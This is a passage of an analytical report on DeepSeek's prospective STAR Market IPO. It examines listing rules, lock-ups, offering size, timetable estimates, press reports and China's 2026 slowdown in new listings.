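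DeepSeek's hardest task will probably be showing that it is independent of High-Flyer. The CSRC requires a company's assets, staff, finances and management to be independent of its controller's other businesses. Dealings between them must not be plainly unfair or seriously weaken that independence. DeepSeek will have to show who now owns the chips that High-Flyer bought, what DeepSeek paid for computing and whether the two still share staff. It must also show that it owns its technology. The exchange's review questions, since repealed, covered companies that license their main technology or rent property from their controller, so reviewers are used to the problem.

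None of this has to stop the listing. DeepSeek has enough money to buy the equipment it uses, or to rent it at a market price under a written contract. Its past accounts are harder to fix. If High-Flyer supplied computing for free, they may understate what DeepSeek's models cost to develop, and the auditors might have to restate them.

### When existing shareholders could sell

Chinese company law bars anyone who held shares before an IPO from selling them for a year after trading begins. The controlling shareholder has to wait three years. Under CSRC guidance from 2021, anyone who became a shareholder in the 12 months before the application cannot sell those shares until three years after acquiring them.

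If DeepSeek applied in April 2027, both of its funding rounds would fall within the 12 months before the application. The National AI fund could not sell its June 2026 shares until about June 2029, or its second-round shares until about the end of 2029. The fund's exemption from the five-year contractual lock-up is therefore less valuable than it first appears. If DeepSeek waited until July 2027 to apply, the three-year rule would no longer cover the June shares, but the fund would still have to hold them for one year after trading began. If trading began in December 2027, the fund could sell them in December 2028, only about six months sooner.

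The two partnerships that hold the commercial investors' shares may have to wait longer to sell. Liang controls both, so the exchange would probably apply the controller's three-year lock-up to them. If trading began in August 2027, that lock-up would last until August 2030. Tencent's five-year restriction lasts even longer, until at least mid-2031.

If DeepSeek is unprofitable when it lists, its senior people would face a longer lock-up. STAR Market rules would bar its controller, directors, managers and core technical staff from selling their existing shares for three full financial years, unless the company makes a profit sooner. For a 2027 listing, those years would be 2028, 2029 and 2030. Ordinary employees who own shares directly could sell after one year. An IPO might therefore initially do least for the leading researchers whom DeepSeek most needs to keep.

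### How much DeepSeek would have to sell

The STAR Market rules require a company to offer the public at least 25% of its enlarged share capital, or 10% if that capital exceeds 400 million yuan. The exchange kept both minimums when it revised the rules in 2024. Share capital here means the total face value of the shares, normally 1 yuan each, not their market value. DeepSeek's registered capital is only 19.9 million yuan, so to qualify for the 10% minimum it would have to create many more shares, probably during the conversion. It can do this by turning money that investors paid above face value into share capital.

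Suppose investors value DeepSeek at 600 billion yuan before the sale. If the new shares must make up 10% of the enlarged company, the existing shares, worth 600 billion, make up the other 90%. The whole company is then worth 600 / 0.9, or 666.7 billion, and the sale raises 66.7 billion. At the 25% minimum, DeepSeek would have to raise 200 billion. If regulators let it sell only 5%, it would have to raise 31.6 billion.

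At 66.7 billion yuan, the offering would be among the mainland's largest ever. Agricultural Bank of China raised 68.5 billion in Shanghai in 2010, and PetroChina raised 66.8 billion there in 2007. On the STAR Market, the chipmaker SMIC raised 53.2 billion in 2020. CXMT's $8 billion offering in July 2026 was about the same size as SMIC's.

DeepSeek's smallest permitted offering would raise about as much as all mainland IPOs did in 2024. According to Deloitte China, the 100 IPOs that year raised 66.8 billion yuan, and the 114 in 2025 raised about 129.6 billion. Even in April 2026, when the market was much busier, 19 new listings raised only 21.2 billion yuan, according to the China Association for Public Companies (2026).

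The banks could reduce the immediate strain by placing perhaps 30% of the offering with strategic investors, who agree to hold their shares for at least a year. That would still leave almost 47 billion yuan for other buyers. DeepSeek cannot avoid the problem by choosing to raise less money, because the amount depends on its valuation and the minimum public share.

### The earliest plausible trading date

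CXMT and Unitree obtained registration in three to six months, according to Yicai. They are the best guides to how fast a large, favoured company can do so. CXMT was probably the slower of the two. The exchange accepted its application on 30 December 2025, but it had already gone through the confidential pre-review, which the published dates don't include.

The table assumes that DeepSeek has converted and begins tutoring in mid-December 2026. It allows about three weeks between the end of tutoring and acceptance, and five weeks between registration and trading, as in Moore Threads' listing.

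| Milestone | Minimum tutoring, three-month review | Minimum tutoring, six-month review | Tutoring as long as MetaX's, six-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring ends | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-March 2027 | Mid-July 2027 |
| Exchange accepts application | Early April 2027 | Early April 2027 | Early August 2027 |
| CSRC registers offering | Early July 2027 | Early October 2027 | Early February 2028 |
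| Trading begins | Mid-August 2027 | Mid-November 2027 | Mid-March 2028 |

DeepSeek could plausibly list as early as August 2027, but November is a better estimate if it gets favourable treatment. Moore Threads took about 11 months from the start of tutoring to its first day of trading, and at that pace DeepSeek would also start trading in November. To list in August, DeepSeek would need the shortest normal tutoring period and a review as quick as the fastest of 2026, despite its complicated ties to its founder's hedge fund and the near-record size of its offering.

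The authorities moved faster for SMIC, which began trading on 16 July 2020, 45 days after the exchange accepted its application. At that speed DeepSeek could list in late May 2027. But SMIC had already been publishing audited accounts for 16 years as a Hong Kong-listed company, while DeepSeek has never published any.

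## What has been reported about DeepSeek's timetable

Five news organisations have reported since July 2026 that DeepSeek is preparing an IPO. The reports that give a date for trading put it in 2027. Reuters reported that DeepSeek wants to begin the process by the end of 2026, which is the most specific claim about the coming weeks. An application before the new year now looks very unlikely. Trading in early 2027, which two October reports suggested, is hardly possible under the ordinary procedure.

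### The reports in order

The table credits each claim to the outlet that first reported it. Many readers will have seen these claims in summaries such as TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026), which covers Bloomberg's July report, or the broker StoneX's page on DeepSeek, which covers reporting by the Financial Times.

| Date in 2026 | Outlet | Source | Claim | What has happened since |
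|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | Bloomberg | People familiar with the matter | DeepSeek is talking to accountants and banks, may apply this year and aims to list in 2027 | Reuters reported that it had hired a bank |
| Mid-July | The Information | Three people with knowledge of the matter | DeepSeek is planning a possible Shanghai offering in 2027 | Later reports also named Shanghai |
| 25 July | Bloomberg | Unnamed people | DeepSeek has begun preparing and may apply this year | The paused funding round resumed, and the new investors were in the company registry by 19 November |
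| 9 September | Reuters | Two people familiar with the matter | DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities for a STAR Market listing and aims to begin the process by the end of the year | CITIC bought about 1.3% of DeepSeek |
| 9 September | Financial Times | Unclear | Liang is screening investors himself, partly to keep control and avoid governance problems before an IPO | The investors came in through a partnership that Liang's company runs |
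| Mid-September | Reuters | Unclear | DeepSeek plans to make Yan Wentao its finance chief | DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer in late September |
| 6 October | Bloomberg | Unnamed people | DeepSeek will restructure after the funding round to prepare for an IPO in early 2027 | The new investors now own their shares |
| 22 October | Wall Street Journal | People familiar with the matter | DeepSeek is speeding up preparations for a possible Shanghai listing early in 2027 | Its registered capital in November suggests that it had not yet become a joint-stock company |

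The claims about people and money have proved the most accurate. CITIC became a shareholder within weeks of the Reuters report, and DeepSeek did hire a finance chief. The Financial Times report fits later accounts of DeepSeek vetting the investors behind each fund, which would also help it answer the exchange's questions about the partnerships. The journalists' sources evidently knew a good deal about the company, but their dates may still be wrong, because a company can hire a bank and a finance chief long before it decides which month to list.

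### Starting, applying and trading

An IPO "this year" could mean that a company begins tutoring, applies to the exchange or starts trading this year. Even at the pace of the fastest large listings of 2026, DeepSeek would need at least eight months to get from the start of tutoring to the start of trading.

| Event | Reported date | Who reported it | Earliest likely date if tutoring begins in mid-December |
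|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek begins the process | By the end of 2026 | Reuters, September | Mid-December 2026 |
| DeepSeek applies to the exchange | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Bloomberg, July | Late March 2027 |
| Trading begins | 2027 | Bloomberg and The Information, July | Mid-August 2027 |
| Trading begins | Second quarter of 2027 at the earliest | Gordon, July | Mid-August 2027 |
| Trading begins | Early 2027 | Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, October | Mid-August 2027 |

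Headlines often gave the date of one event as the date of another. Dina's article for The Next Web was summarized as "A DeepSeek IPO could come as soon as this year", although Bloomberg had reported only that the company might apply this year. In October, TechNode described the Journal's report as being about "a potential Shanghai listing early next year". Jornal de Brasília's *DeepSeek capta US$ 15 bilhões em nova rodada de financiamento* (2026), probably drawing on the same report, presented this possibility as DeepSeek's goal. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, wrote that analysts thought the funding round had set the stage for an imminent listing, which is a reasonable opinion about what companies do after raising money but adds no new information about dates. The American Bazaar's *DeepSeek targets $12 billion funding round* (2026) more carefully mentioned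 only a potential IPO in 2027.

Translation may have added to the confusion. The Chinese term for registering the start of tutoring is 辅导备案, and English-language articles often translate 备案 as "filing". A banker who told a reporter that DeepSeek would "file" by December might have meant the tutoring registration, which comes at least three months before the application. In that case, Bloomberg's July report and Reuters' September report would describe the same plan. If Bloomberg's sources meant the application, the plan had probably slipped by September, because a company that begins tutoring in December cannot normally apply before March.

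To apply by 31 December, DeepSeek would have had to begin tutoring by the end of September. But on 6 October Bloomberg was still describing a restructuring that would follow the funding round. Of the "late 2026 or early 2027" window, late 2026 is therefore almost certainly no longer possible, though an application in late March would just about fit early 2027.

Trading is much harder to fit into early 2027. If DeepSeek had begun tutoring on 22 October, the day of the Journal's report, it could have finished in late January, and the exchange might have accepted its application in mid-February. After a three-month review, trading would begin in mid-June. Even if officials moved as fast as they did for SMIC in 2020, the shares would not trade until the end of March. The October sources may have meant the application when they said "listing", or they may have been too optimistic. Gordon's date,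 the second quarter at the earliest, is still possible only if DeepSeek begins tutoring in December and its application moves as fast as SMIC's did.

### Why the accounts matter

In July, one person told Bloomberg that DeepSeek would finish its accounts by the end of December and had to do so before applying to list, as Dina recounted. TMTPost's (钛媒体) *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, a Chinese account of the foreign reports, also said that the application date depended on when the accounts were ready. The December target therefore seems to come from one person speaking more than two months before DeepSeek had a chief financial officer.

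TMTPost mentioned financial reports but did not say they were audited. The exchange needs both the company's accounts and an outside accounting firm's audit report on them. In mid-July DeepSeek was still in talks with accounting advisers, so an auditor who started soon afterwards would have had about five months to examine three years of business, including the dealings with High-Flyer. That is possible for a company of a few hundred people, but it leaves little time to restate old figures.

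Accounts finished by the end of December also can't cover all of 2026. They would probably run to the end of June or September, and under the exchange's rules they would soon expire.

| Accounts cover the period to | Normally valid until | With the longest extension |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 31 March 2027 |
| 30 September 2026 | 31 March 2027 | 30 June 2027 |
| 31 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 | 30 September 2027 |

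If DeepSeek begins tutoring in mid-December, the exchange would accept its application in early April at the earliest. By then the June accounts would be unusable, and the September ones would need an extension. This is another reason to apply with accounts for the whole of 2026, which its auditors could finish by the end of March if they had already checked the earlier periods. The December target looks like a step towards those accounts, and missing it by a few weeks would do little harm. A delay to the full-year audit would matter more because it could push the application past April.

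Full-year accounts would also make it easier for DeepSeek to qualify. Two people with knowledge of its finances told The Information that it had revenue of about 475 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. If that leaked figure is right, its 2026 accounts should comfortably pass the STAR Market's revenue-only test, which requires 300 million yuan.

Another leaked figure is hard to reconcile with that one. In July, Yang, Liu and Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Nears $500 Million, Boosting Fundraise and IPO Plans* put the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year) at $400 million to $500 million. Even the lower number is about 225 million yuan a month. If DeepSeek earned that much in both June and July, it earned only about 25 million yuan in the previous five months combined. Sales may have jumped in the summer, or the two figures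 may measure different things. For example, one might include customers' prepayments and the other only the tokens they have used. An auditor would have to resolve this before DeepSeek could publish a prospectus.

### How independent the reports are

Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Taps CITIC Securities for Potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) only repeats Reuters, as do the other September articles about the bank. The original reports are more independent of one another. The Information published its July article within hours of Bloomberg's, and almost an hour and a half after TechNode had summarised Bloomberg's report, so its reporters could have seen that report. But they cited three sources of their own and had revenue figures that would have been hard to gather in so short a time. Reuters added the bank's name in September. The same day, the Chinese portal 金融界 also reported in its headline that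 CITIC had already started due diligence, the checks a bank makes before it vouches for a company.

Still, the reporters may have been talking to the same small group of people. DeepSeek was seeking money from private investors from July to October, and those investors would naturally have asked when it planned to list. Bloomberg and The Information reported the listing plans alongside the funding round in July, and the Journal did the same in October. If DeepSeek's managers gave every prospective investor the same date, five newsrooms could have heard it from five people without anyone checking it.

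People with shares to sell also gain when buyers expect an IPO soon, so the more optimistic dates warrant some caution. DeepSeek itself, however, had more willing investors than it wanted and little need to exaggerate. The appointment of a finance chief and CITIC's investment are better evidence of serious preparation than any of the dates, because they cost money and others could observe them.

All the reports in the table appeared before the CSRC reportedly told banks in November to pause new listings. Even if DeepSeek was speeding up its listing in October, its bankers may since have told it to wait. The October reports are therefore much better evidence of what the company wanted than of what it can do now.

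Cryptopolitan, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, returned to the subject in November, but its report adds little because the main claims had earlier sources. Reuters had reported the aim of starting by the end of the year on 9 September. The claim that regulators were questioning revenue from state-backed customers probably came from coverage of robot makers. The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026) reported on 21 September that regulators doubted whether revenue from state-backed projects reflected real demand. The Information's *China Curbs Humanoid IPOs After Unitree’s Volatile Debut* also described tighter approval for these companies. Both articles were about humanoid robots, so applying their claims to DeepSeek is an extrapolation. It is unclear whether Cryptopolitan had its own sources, so its report should not count as separate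 confirmation of the timetable.

### Signs in the public record

DeepSeek has disclosed very little about its listing plans. On 15 July it had neither applied to list nor published a plan, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，“AI四小强”的估值都要重算了*. StoneX later noted that there was still no prospectus and advised investors to treat the timing as provisional. DeepSeek did not comment when a reporter asked about its funding round in October (Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026)). The company registry confirmed the new investors less than a month later, so DeepSeek's silence is not a good reason to disbelieve the listing reports either.

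DeepSeek had probably not converted to a joint-stock company by November. The company registry still listed its registered capital as only 19.9 million yuan that month, and conversion would normally have raised that figure a great deal. When DeepSeek converts, the 有限公司 (limited company) in its registered name will change to 股份有限公司 (joint-stock company).

This makes the year-end target reported by Reuters look tight. Companies normally convert before they begin tutoring, and conversion often takes a few months. If DeepSeek waited for its new shareholders to appear in the registry, which happened on or before 19 November, it would have had only about six weeks to convert and register for tutoring by the end of the year. It may have done much of the work in advance. "Beginning the process" could also refer to the conversion, in which case DeepSeek could meet the target and still be several months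 from applying.

A tutoring registration would be easier to interpret. The robot maker Deep Robotics, also from Hangzhou, began tutoring on 23 December 2025. *China's tech firms accelerate IPO process* (2025) reports that the Global Times had found the entry on the CSRC's website by the next day, with CITIC Securities named as the adviser. A registration by DeepSeek would probably be reported just as quickly. TechNode's summary of the Journal's October report mentions preparations but no registration, though DeepSeek could have registered since.

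Caixin Global (2025) reported that Deep Robotics aimed to finish its tutoring by June 2026, about six months after it began. If DeepSeek registered in mid-December and took about as long, it would apply in late June 2027. With a three-month review, its shares would start trading around mid-November.

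## How the regulator slowed new listings in 2026

Mainland China had many IPOs in the first half of 2026 and very few in the autumn. The slowdown began in July, four months before the CSRC reportedly told banks to pause. It has mostly delayed companies, since listing committees still approve nearly every company they consider. In early December, a few technology companies were again moving through the later stages of the listing process. But the exchanges had not accepted a new application for three weeks, and acceptance is the first decision DeepSeek would need from an exchange.

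The annual totals are still high. By 30 November, 137 companies had listed, 39.8% more than a year earlier, and the money raised had more than doubled to 215.7 billion yuan, according to *11月IPO“控速”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial portal 中金在线. 金融界's *A股IPO节奏或迎再平衡* (2026) gives a higher total of 229.4 billion yuan by 25 November. Of that, 106.9 billion came from only 21 offerings on the STAR Market.

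CXMT alone accounts for 66.6 billion yuan (about $9.8 billion), or 29% of the year's total. Press reports put its July offering at $8 billion. An over-allotment option, which lets the banks sell up to 15% more shares when demand is strong, could explain most of the difference. If the larger figure is right, the market has already absorbed one offering this year about as big as DeepSeek's would have to be, though technology shares were near their peak at the time.

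### Longer waits and few rejections

The table uses figures from the data provider Wind that Yicai published on 5 November. The second period lasts about 4.2 months, so the monthly rates are easier to compare than the totals.

| Stage | First half of 2026 | Per month | 1 July to 5 November | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 242 | 40.3 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Committee reviews | 103 | 17.2 | 40 | 9.5 |
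| Reviews passed | 99 (96.1%) | 16.5 | 39 (97.5%) | 9.3 |
| Applications terminated | 32 | 5.3 | 43 | 10.2 |

Monthly acceptances of listing applications fell by 96% and monthly reviews by 45%, while the pass rate rose slightly. Officials appear to have almost stopped accepting new applications in July without changing the standards for approval.

Much of the fall in acceptances is seasonal, however. Companies can normally use accounts to the end of December only until the end of June, so they hurry to apply before then. *IPO要暂停了？一线求证* (2026), by the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, reports that the exchanges accepted 198 applications in June, compared with 44 from January to May, or about nine a month.

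Acceptances also dropped after the first half of 2025. Cailianshe counted 248 acceptances in 2026 up to early November, 27.18% more than a year earlier, which implies about 195 by the same date in 2025. Press counts at the time gave about 177 for the first half of 2025, some 150 of them in June. That leaves about 18 for July to early November 2025, compared with six in the same months of 2026. Acceptances in those months still fell by about two-thirds from one year to the next, but this is a much smaller decline than the drop from 242 to six within 2026.

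Committee reviews are better evidence of a deliberate slowdown. The exchanges accepted 198 applications in June, so they should have had plenty of companies ready for review by the autumn. But the number of reviews fell every month until October, when it reached its lowest level since June 2025, according to *10月仅4家上会，A股IPO持续降温！* (中金在线, 2026). The table also includes Cailianshe's monthly acceptance figures and the November figures from *IPO月报｜11月A股首发上会数略有回升* (王, 2026).

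| Month of 2026 | Applications accepted | Committee reviews | Companies that began trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 1 | 17 | 14 |
| August | 2 | 11 | 17 |
| September | 3 | 9 | 21 |
| October | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| November | 3 | 6 | 5 |

New listings kept rising until September because companies that had passed review earlier were still selling their shares. From July to October, 61 companies began trading but committees considered only 41, so the supply of approved companies was shrinking. With so few reviews in October and November, listings will probably stay low into January even if officials relax now.

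The monthly number of terminations nearly doubled, but few were formal refusals. 王 found that all eight companies that ended their applications in November withdrew voluntarily, mainly because of doubts about whether their earnings would last. Tian Lihui, a finance professor at Nankai University, told Yicai that many applicants' results had worsened after they applied, particularly in the chip industry. Because such companies often withdraw before a committee votes, the high pass rate makes the process look more lenient than it is. The 43 terminations in four months were only about a tenth of the queue, and most applicants have stayed in it.

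### The October sell-off and the reported pause

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 8.54% in October, its worst month in ten years. The previous worst was October 2018, when it fell 8.29%. Technology shares had been falling for longer. Cailianshe cites a calculation by the investment bank CICC that the main indexes for the STAR Market and ChiNext, Shenzhen's board for growth companies, had lost nearly 45% since the end of June.

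On 3 November the Financial Times reported that the CSRC had informally told investment banks in the preceding days to halt IPOs and large share sales by existing shareholders until markets recovered. The newspaper cited three people familiar with the discussions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports China Regulator Told Banks to Pause IPOs* (2026).

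Cailianshe made its own inquiries and published a milder account the next day. It reported that some securities firms had heard they should slow or even stop their IPO work, but the people it interviewed expected uneven tightening. A senior banker said officials would be more careful about large offerings, which might have to wait for a suitable moment. Both articles suggest that guidance went out, but they differ on how strict it was. Events since then fit Cailianshe's account better.

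Neither article included a comment from the CSRC. Securities regulators came closest to an official response on 27 November, in a statement about listings after a meeting of China's cabinet. They promised more precise support for good technology companies, provided the market stayed stable, and said they would keep out "fake technology" companies and those with inflated results. 金融界 took this to mean that the pace of IPOs might be rebalanced. The statement favours companies like DeepSeek, but it also gives officials a public reason to delay their listings if the market becomes unstable.

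The authorities were trying to raise demand for shares at the same time. On 3 November the central bank ran a 100 billion yuan swap operation, its first in almost two years. In these swaps, securities firms, funds and insurers exchange hard-to-sell assets for government securities, then use those to raise cash for buying shares. Officials had cut the rate on central bank funding for share-buyback loans to 1%, and late in the month they promised to make buybacks easier. The STAR Market index rose by almost 10% on 4 November. Investors were probably reacting to the whole package, so the jump doesn't show how much the IPO restrictions contributed.

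### What went ahead after 3 November

Committees met in November, which they would not have done under a full halt. They reviewed six companies and approved them all. Five of the reviews took place between 6 and 13 November, just after the Financial Times report, and the sixth, of the STAR Market applicant 神州半导体, came the following week.

王 counted three new applications accepted in November, one in Shanghai and two in Shenzhen. Wind's tally on 4 November did not yet include them, and the exchanges accepted nothing after the middle of the month, so they probably accepted all three within about ten days of the reported guidance. Acceptance can come days or weeks after a company applies, so these three companies may well have applied before their banks heard about the guidance. TMTPost reported on 7 December that the total for the year was still 251.

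The weekly figures below come from 中金在线's *览富数据：A股IPO动态数据周报（截至2026年12月5日）* (2026) and its earlier editions of 31 October, 21 November and 28 November.

| Week | Accepted | Reviewed | Registered by the CSRC | Began trading | Terminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26–31 October | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 16–21 November | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 23–28 November | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 November–5 December | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

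The last week of November was the quietest. That week, the CSRC registered 微容科技, a capacitor maker that had waited at least a month since passing its committee review in October. The industrial-controls company 傲拓科技 also began trading on the STAR Market. Companies usually start trading a week or two after they sell their shares, so 傲拓科技 probably sold its shares in the second half of November, well after the reported pause.

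The schedule for 7 to 11 December was a little fuller. 证券时报's *本周，6.5万元市值顶格打新* (2026) listed three committee reviews and one share sale, an 805 million yuan offering by the electronics-materials maker 优邦科技. The week before had no share sales. Including the review in the first week, committees would consider four companies by 11 December, as many as in all of October.

In its November article, 中金在线 suggested that ten or more reviews a month would signal that the tightening had ended. Reviews could reach that number in December if the pace holds. Registrations and acceptances have not picked up in the same way, so the pause has eased only for companies that were already far along in the listing process.

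The end of December will be a better test of whether the exchanges are limiting the applications they accept, because accounts to 30 June expire then and companies will have the same reason to hurry as in June. If the exchanges accept only a handful, it will be hard to attribute the low number to the time of year.

### Whether favoured technology companies got through

Several companies advanced towards listing before the market turned. CXMT and Unitree had fast reviews, and Yicai reported that the CSRC registered the AI-chip designer Enflame for the STAR Market on 9 July. By August, listing committees were already meeting less often, and in September officials separately began to hold back listings by makers of humanoid robots.

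xFusion, a server maker that Huawei used to own, passed the listing committee after the reported pause, in the week following the Financial Times report. It wants to raise 8 billion yuan on ChiNext, making it one of only seven companies in the early-November queue seeking more than 5 billion. Its sponsor is CITIC Securities, the bank reportedly preparing DeepSeek's IPO. Officials were evidently willing to let a large, strategically useful company continue.

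But a committee's approval alone does not add shares to the market, and the CSRC had not registered xFusion's offering by 5 December. The CSRC's 20 working days to decide should end around the middle of the month, unless it has sent further questions. A quick sale after registration would be good evidence that officials make exceptions for favoured companies even when the offering is big.

Yangtze Memory, another chipmaker, is closer to DeepSeek in importance and size. It is seeking 33 billion yuan on the STAR Market, the largest amount in the queue, and had not sold any shares by early December either. The technology companies that listed in November and early December were far smaller. November's five new listings raised a total of 3.0 billion yuan, down from 10.9 billion for October's nine.

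Being in a favoured industry does not guarantee a listing either. In the week to 5 December, two suppliers to the chip industry, 成都莱普 and 上海超硅, withdrew their STAR Market applications. 纽脉医疗, a medical-device company that had yet to make a profit, withdrew its own in November, less than five months after the exchange accepted it. DeepSeek is much better known than any of them and will probably get more help from officials. So far, such help seems to speed up the review, but it has not yet brought a very large offering to market during this pause.

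### Why officials limit the supply of shares

If no new money is entering the market, some investors who buy shares in an IPO will sell other shares to pay for them, and that pushes prices down. Chinese commentators call this drawing blood from the market. The effect is worse in a sell-off, when few people want to buy and some investors who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell. Stopping large sales by existing shareholders follows the same logic, because those shares also need buyers.

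This is a weak argument against most IPOs because the sums are so small. Companies raised about 3 billion yuan through IPOs in November, about 0.15% of the roughly 2 trillion yuan traded in Shanghai and Shenzhen on 4 November, a busy day. Turnover overstates the cash available for new shares, since most purchases use the proceeds of other sales, but 3 billion yuan is still very small. The worry is more reasonable for an offering the size of CXMT's, at 66.6 billion yuan.

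Investors still wanted new shares. November's five new listings rose by an average of 169% on their first day, with 皇冠新材 up 398%, according to 证券时报. The scarcity of new shares probably contributed to these gains. A company whose shares rise by 169% has sold them for only about 37% of the first day's closing price, so limiting the number of IPOs doesn't protect the companies that do list.

A change in how IPOs work has weakened the case further. Until 2016, investors had to pay for all the shares they applied for before they knew how many they would get, so a popular week of offerings could tie up trillions of yuan for days. Now they pay only for the shares they receive, but they must already own other shares to apply. To apply for the maximum number of 优邦科技 shares, an investor needed 65,000 yuan's worth of shares listed in Shenzhen. This requirement gives small investors a modest reason to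 keep the shares they own.

The best remaining argument for the pause is that it could steady the market for a while through investors' expectations, even if its direct effect is negligible. Many small investors believe that new listings push prices down, and they take a pause as a sign of government support. The same belief may make it awkward for officials to resume listings, because investors could read the first large offering as a sign that the support has ended.

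Companies waiting to list have to update their accounts, keep paying advisers and put off projects that the money was meant for. Venture capital funds cannot sell their stakes, which leaves them with less to invest in younger companies. In *Policy Uncertainty and Innovation* (2021), Lin William Cong and Sabrina Howell studied Chinese companies that had been approved to list but were delayed by earlier suspensions. These companies innovated less while they waited and for years after they listed. A delay would hurt DeepSeek less than most companies because it has about 100 billion yuan of new money.

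In early November, 396 companies were in the queue and hoped to raise 428 billion yuan, nearly twice what all IPOs had raised in 2026. Even at the first-half rate of about 17 reviews a month, committees would need almost two years to review them all. This overstates the backlog somewhat, because some companies had already passed review and others will withdraw. But investors know about the queue, so a pause mostly postpones the supply of shares they expect. When it ends, DeepSeek would compete for investors' money with Yangtze Memory and dozens of others.

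### Whether this is routine

People in the industry told Yicai that changes in the pace of IPOs are increasingly routine fine-tuning. On this view, the regulator makes small adjustments every month to balance companies' need for money against what the market can absorb. Supporters can argue that some slowing was to be expected after such a busy first half, since 2026 had already exceeded all of 2025 in both the number of listings and the money raised.

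Li Leilei, a securities analyst quoted by 中金在线, thinks the slowdown resulted from caution by both companies and the regulator. In her view, some companies postponed their offerings because falling prices made it a bad time to sell, particularly for large companies.

That is plausible for companies ready to sell shares, but it explains much less about the earlier stages. A company that applies in October won't set a price for months and can keep its registration for a year, so low prices give it little reason to delay applying or to avoid a committee meeting. Yet the number of reviews fell by more than three-quarters between July and October while hundreds of applicants waited. The exchanges schedule those meetings, so most of the fall was probably official policy.

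"Fine-tuning" fairly describes the summer, when the number of reviews fell by a few each month, but it fits October and November less well. If officials told banks to stop large share sales until the market recovered, they were responding to an emergency, even though they let some small offerings continue.

### Earlier halts

The CSRC has stopped or restricted IPOs many times since the 1990s. The table compares the main episodes since 2008 with the present one.

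| Episode | Trigger | Length | What still went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 to June 2009 | Financial crisis, with the Shanghai index down almost two-thirds from its peak | About nine months | No IPOs |
| November 2012 to January 2014 | Long market slump and checks on applicants' accounts | About 14 months | No IPOs |
| July to November 2015 | Fall of nearly 30% in three weeks | About four months | No IPOs, and some companies returned money they had already collected |
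| From August 2023 | Weak market | More than a year, with no announced end | About 100 IPOs in 2024, a third of the 2023 number |
| From November 2026 | Fall of 8.5% in October, after a much larger fall in technology shares | Still in force in early December | Committee reviews and a few small offerings |

The 2026 slowdown looks most like the one in 2023, when the CSRC also kept the system running but let fewer companies through, although it announced that policy publicly on 27 August 2023. A complete halt would be harder to explain under the registration-based system, which is supposed to let companies and investors decide when shares come to market. A partial slowdown is also easier to prolong, because no official has to announce its end. After the 2023 slowdown began, filings did not fully recover until June 2025, almost two years later.

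The long wait during the 2012 halt gave officials time to clear weak applicants from the queue. The CSRC told applicants to check their own accounts and then inspected a sample, and more than 260 companies withdrew. The recent withdrawals have begun to clear out weak applicants too.

Past reopenings suggest what "until markets recover" might mean. In November 2015 the CSRC restarted IPOs when the Shanghai index was still about 30% below its June peak, but well above its August low. When IPOs resumed in early 2014, the market had hardly risen. Officials seem to have wanted prices to stop falling, but did not wait for them to regain their old level. The difference matters now because the STAR Market index, after falling 45%, would have to rise by more than 80% to return to its June level.

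A pause as short as the one in 2015 would end in early March 2027, before DeepSeek could apply under the ordinary procedure, and might not delay the listing. A pause as long as the one from 2012 to 2014 would last until January 2028.

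## Scrutiny of revenue from state-backed customers

When the pause ends, officials may still hold back companies that depend on sales to state-backed customers, meaning buyers that central or local government owns or finances. In September 2026 the CSRC began questioning such sales at makers of humanoid robots. There is no good evidence yet that it has done the same with developers of AI models, and DeepSeek probably sells little to such customers. Its valuation, which is 74 times annualised revenue even on the most favourable figures, could cause more trouble.

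### Unitree's debut and the curb on robot makers

Unitree, a Hangzhou maker of humanoid and four-legged robots, began trading on the STAR Market on 19 August. Its shares opened at 1,100 yuan, which briefly valued the company at 444.9 billion yuan, according to Gasgoo's *Robot "IPO Wave" Hits the Brakes* (2026). They traded that day at more than five times the IPO price. By 10 September they had fallen to about 500 yuan, and on 21 September Reuters reported in The Straits Times that they were down 55% from their peak.

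Investors who received shares in the IPO still had 2.25 times their money, because the price had risen to five times the IPO price before falling 55%. The people who lost money had bought in the market soon after trading began. Many of them were probably small investors, whose losses tend to put pressure on the CSRC.

Unitree is one of the few profitable makers of humanoid robots. In 2025 it had revenue of 1.708 billion yuan and a net profit of about 278 million yuan. But at its opening price, the company was worth about 260 times that revenue, and on 10 September it was still worth almost 120 times. Investors also began to ask who was buying the robots. Gasgoo reports that research and education customers supplied 73.6% of Unitree's humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and industrial customers only about 9%. Public money funds many university laboratories, although those that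 buy robots to study them have a use for them.

On 9 September The Information reported that the CSRC was tightening approval of listings by humanoid-robot companies. The regulator wanted to cool a sector that had many copycats and few technical breakthroughs. It published no new rule but informally told some investment banks and investment firms that it was raising its standards. Applicants would have a better chance if they showed recurring revenue, shrinking losses or genuine innovation.

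One Reuters source said the guidance had effectively frozen humanoid IPOs for now, while another said there was no formal ban and called it a slowdown in one sector. Both could be right, because window guidance can stop every application without any official refusing one. At least half a dozen humanoid companies were preparing to list, including Deep Robotics, X Square Robot and AGIBOT. Those three did not answer when Reuters asked whether regulators had slowed them down, and the CSRC did not respond to Reuters either.

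The published figures don't settle the question either. The exchanges accepted only three applications from all industries in September, so outsiders cannot tell how much longer robot makers waited than other applicants. Since November, the market-wide pause has made the two policies even harder to tell apart.

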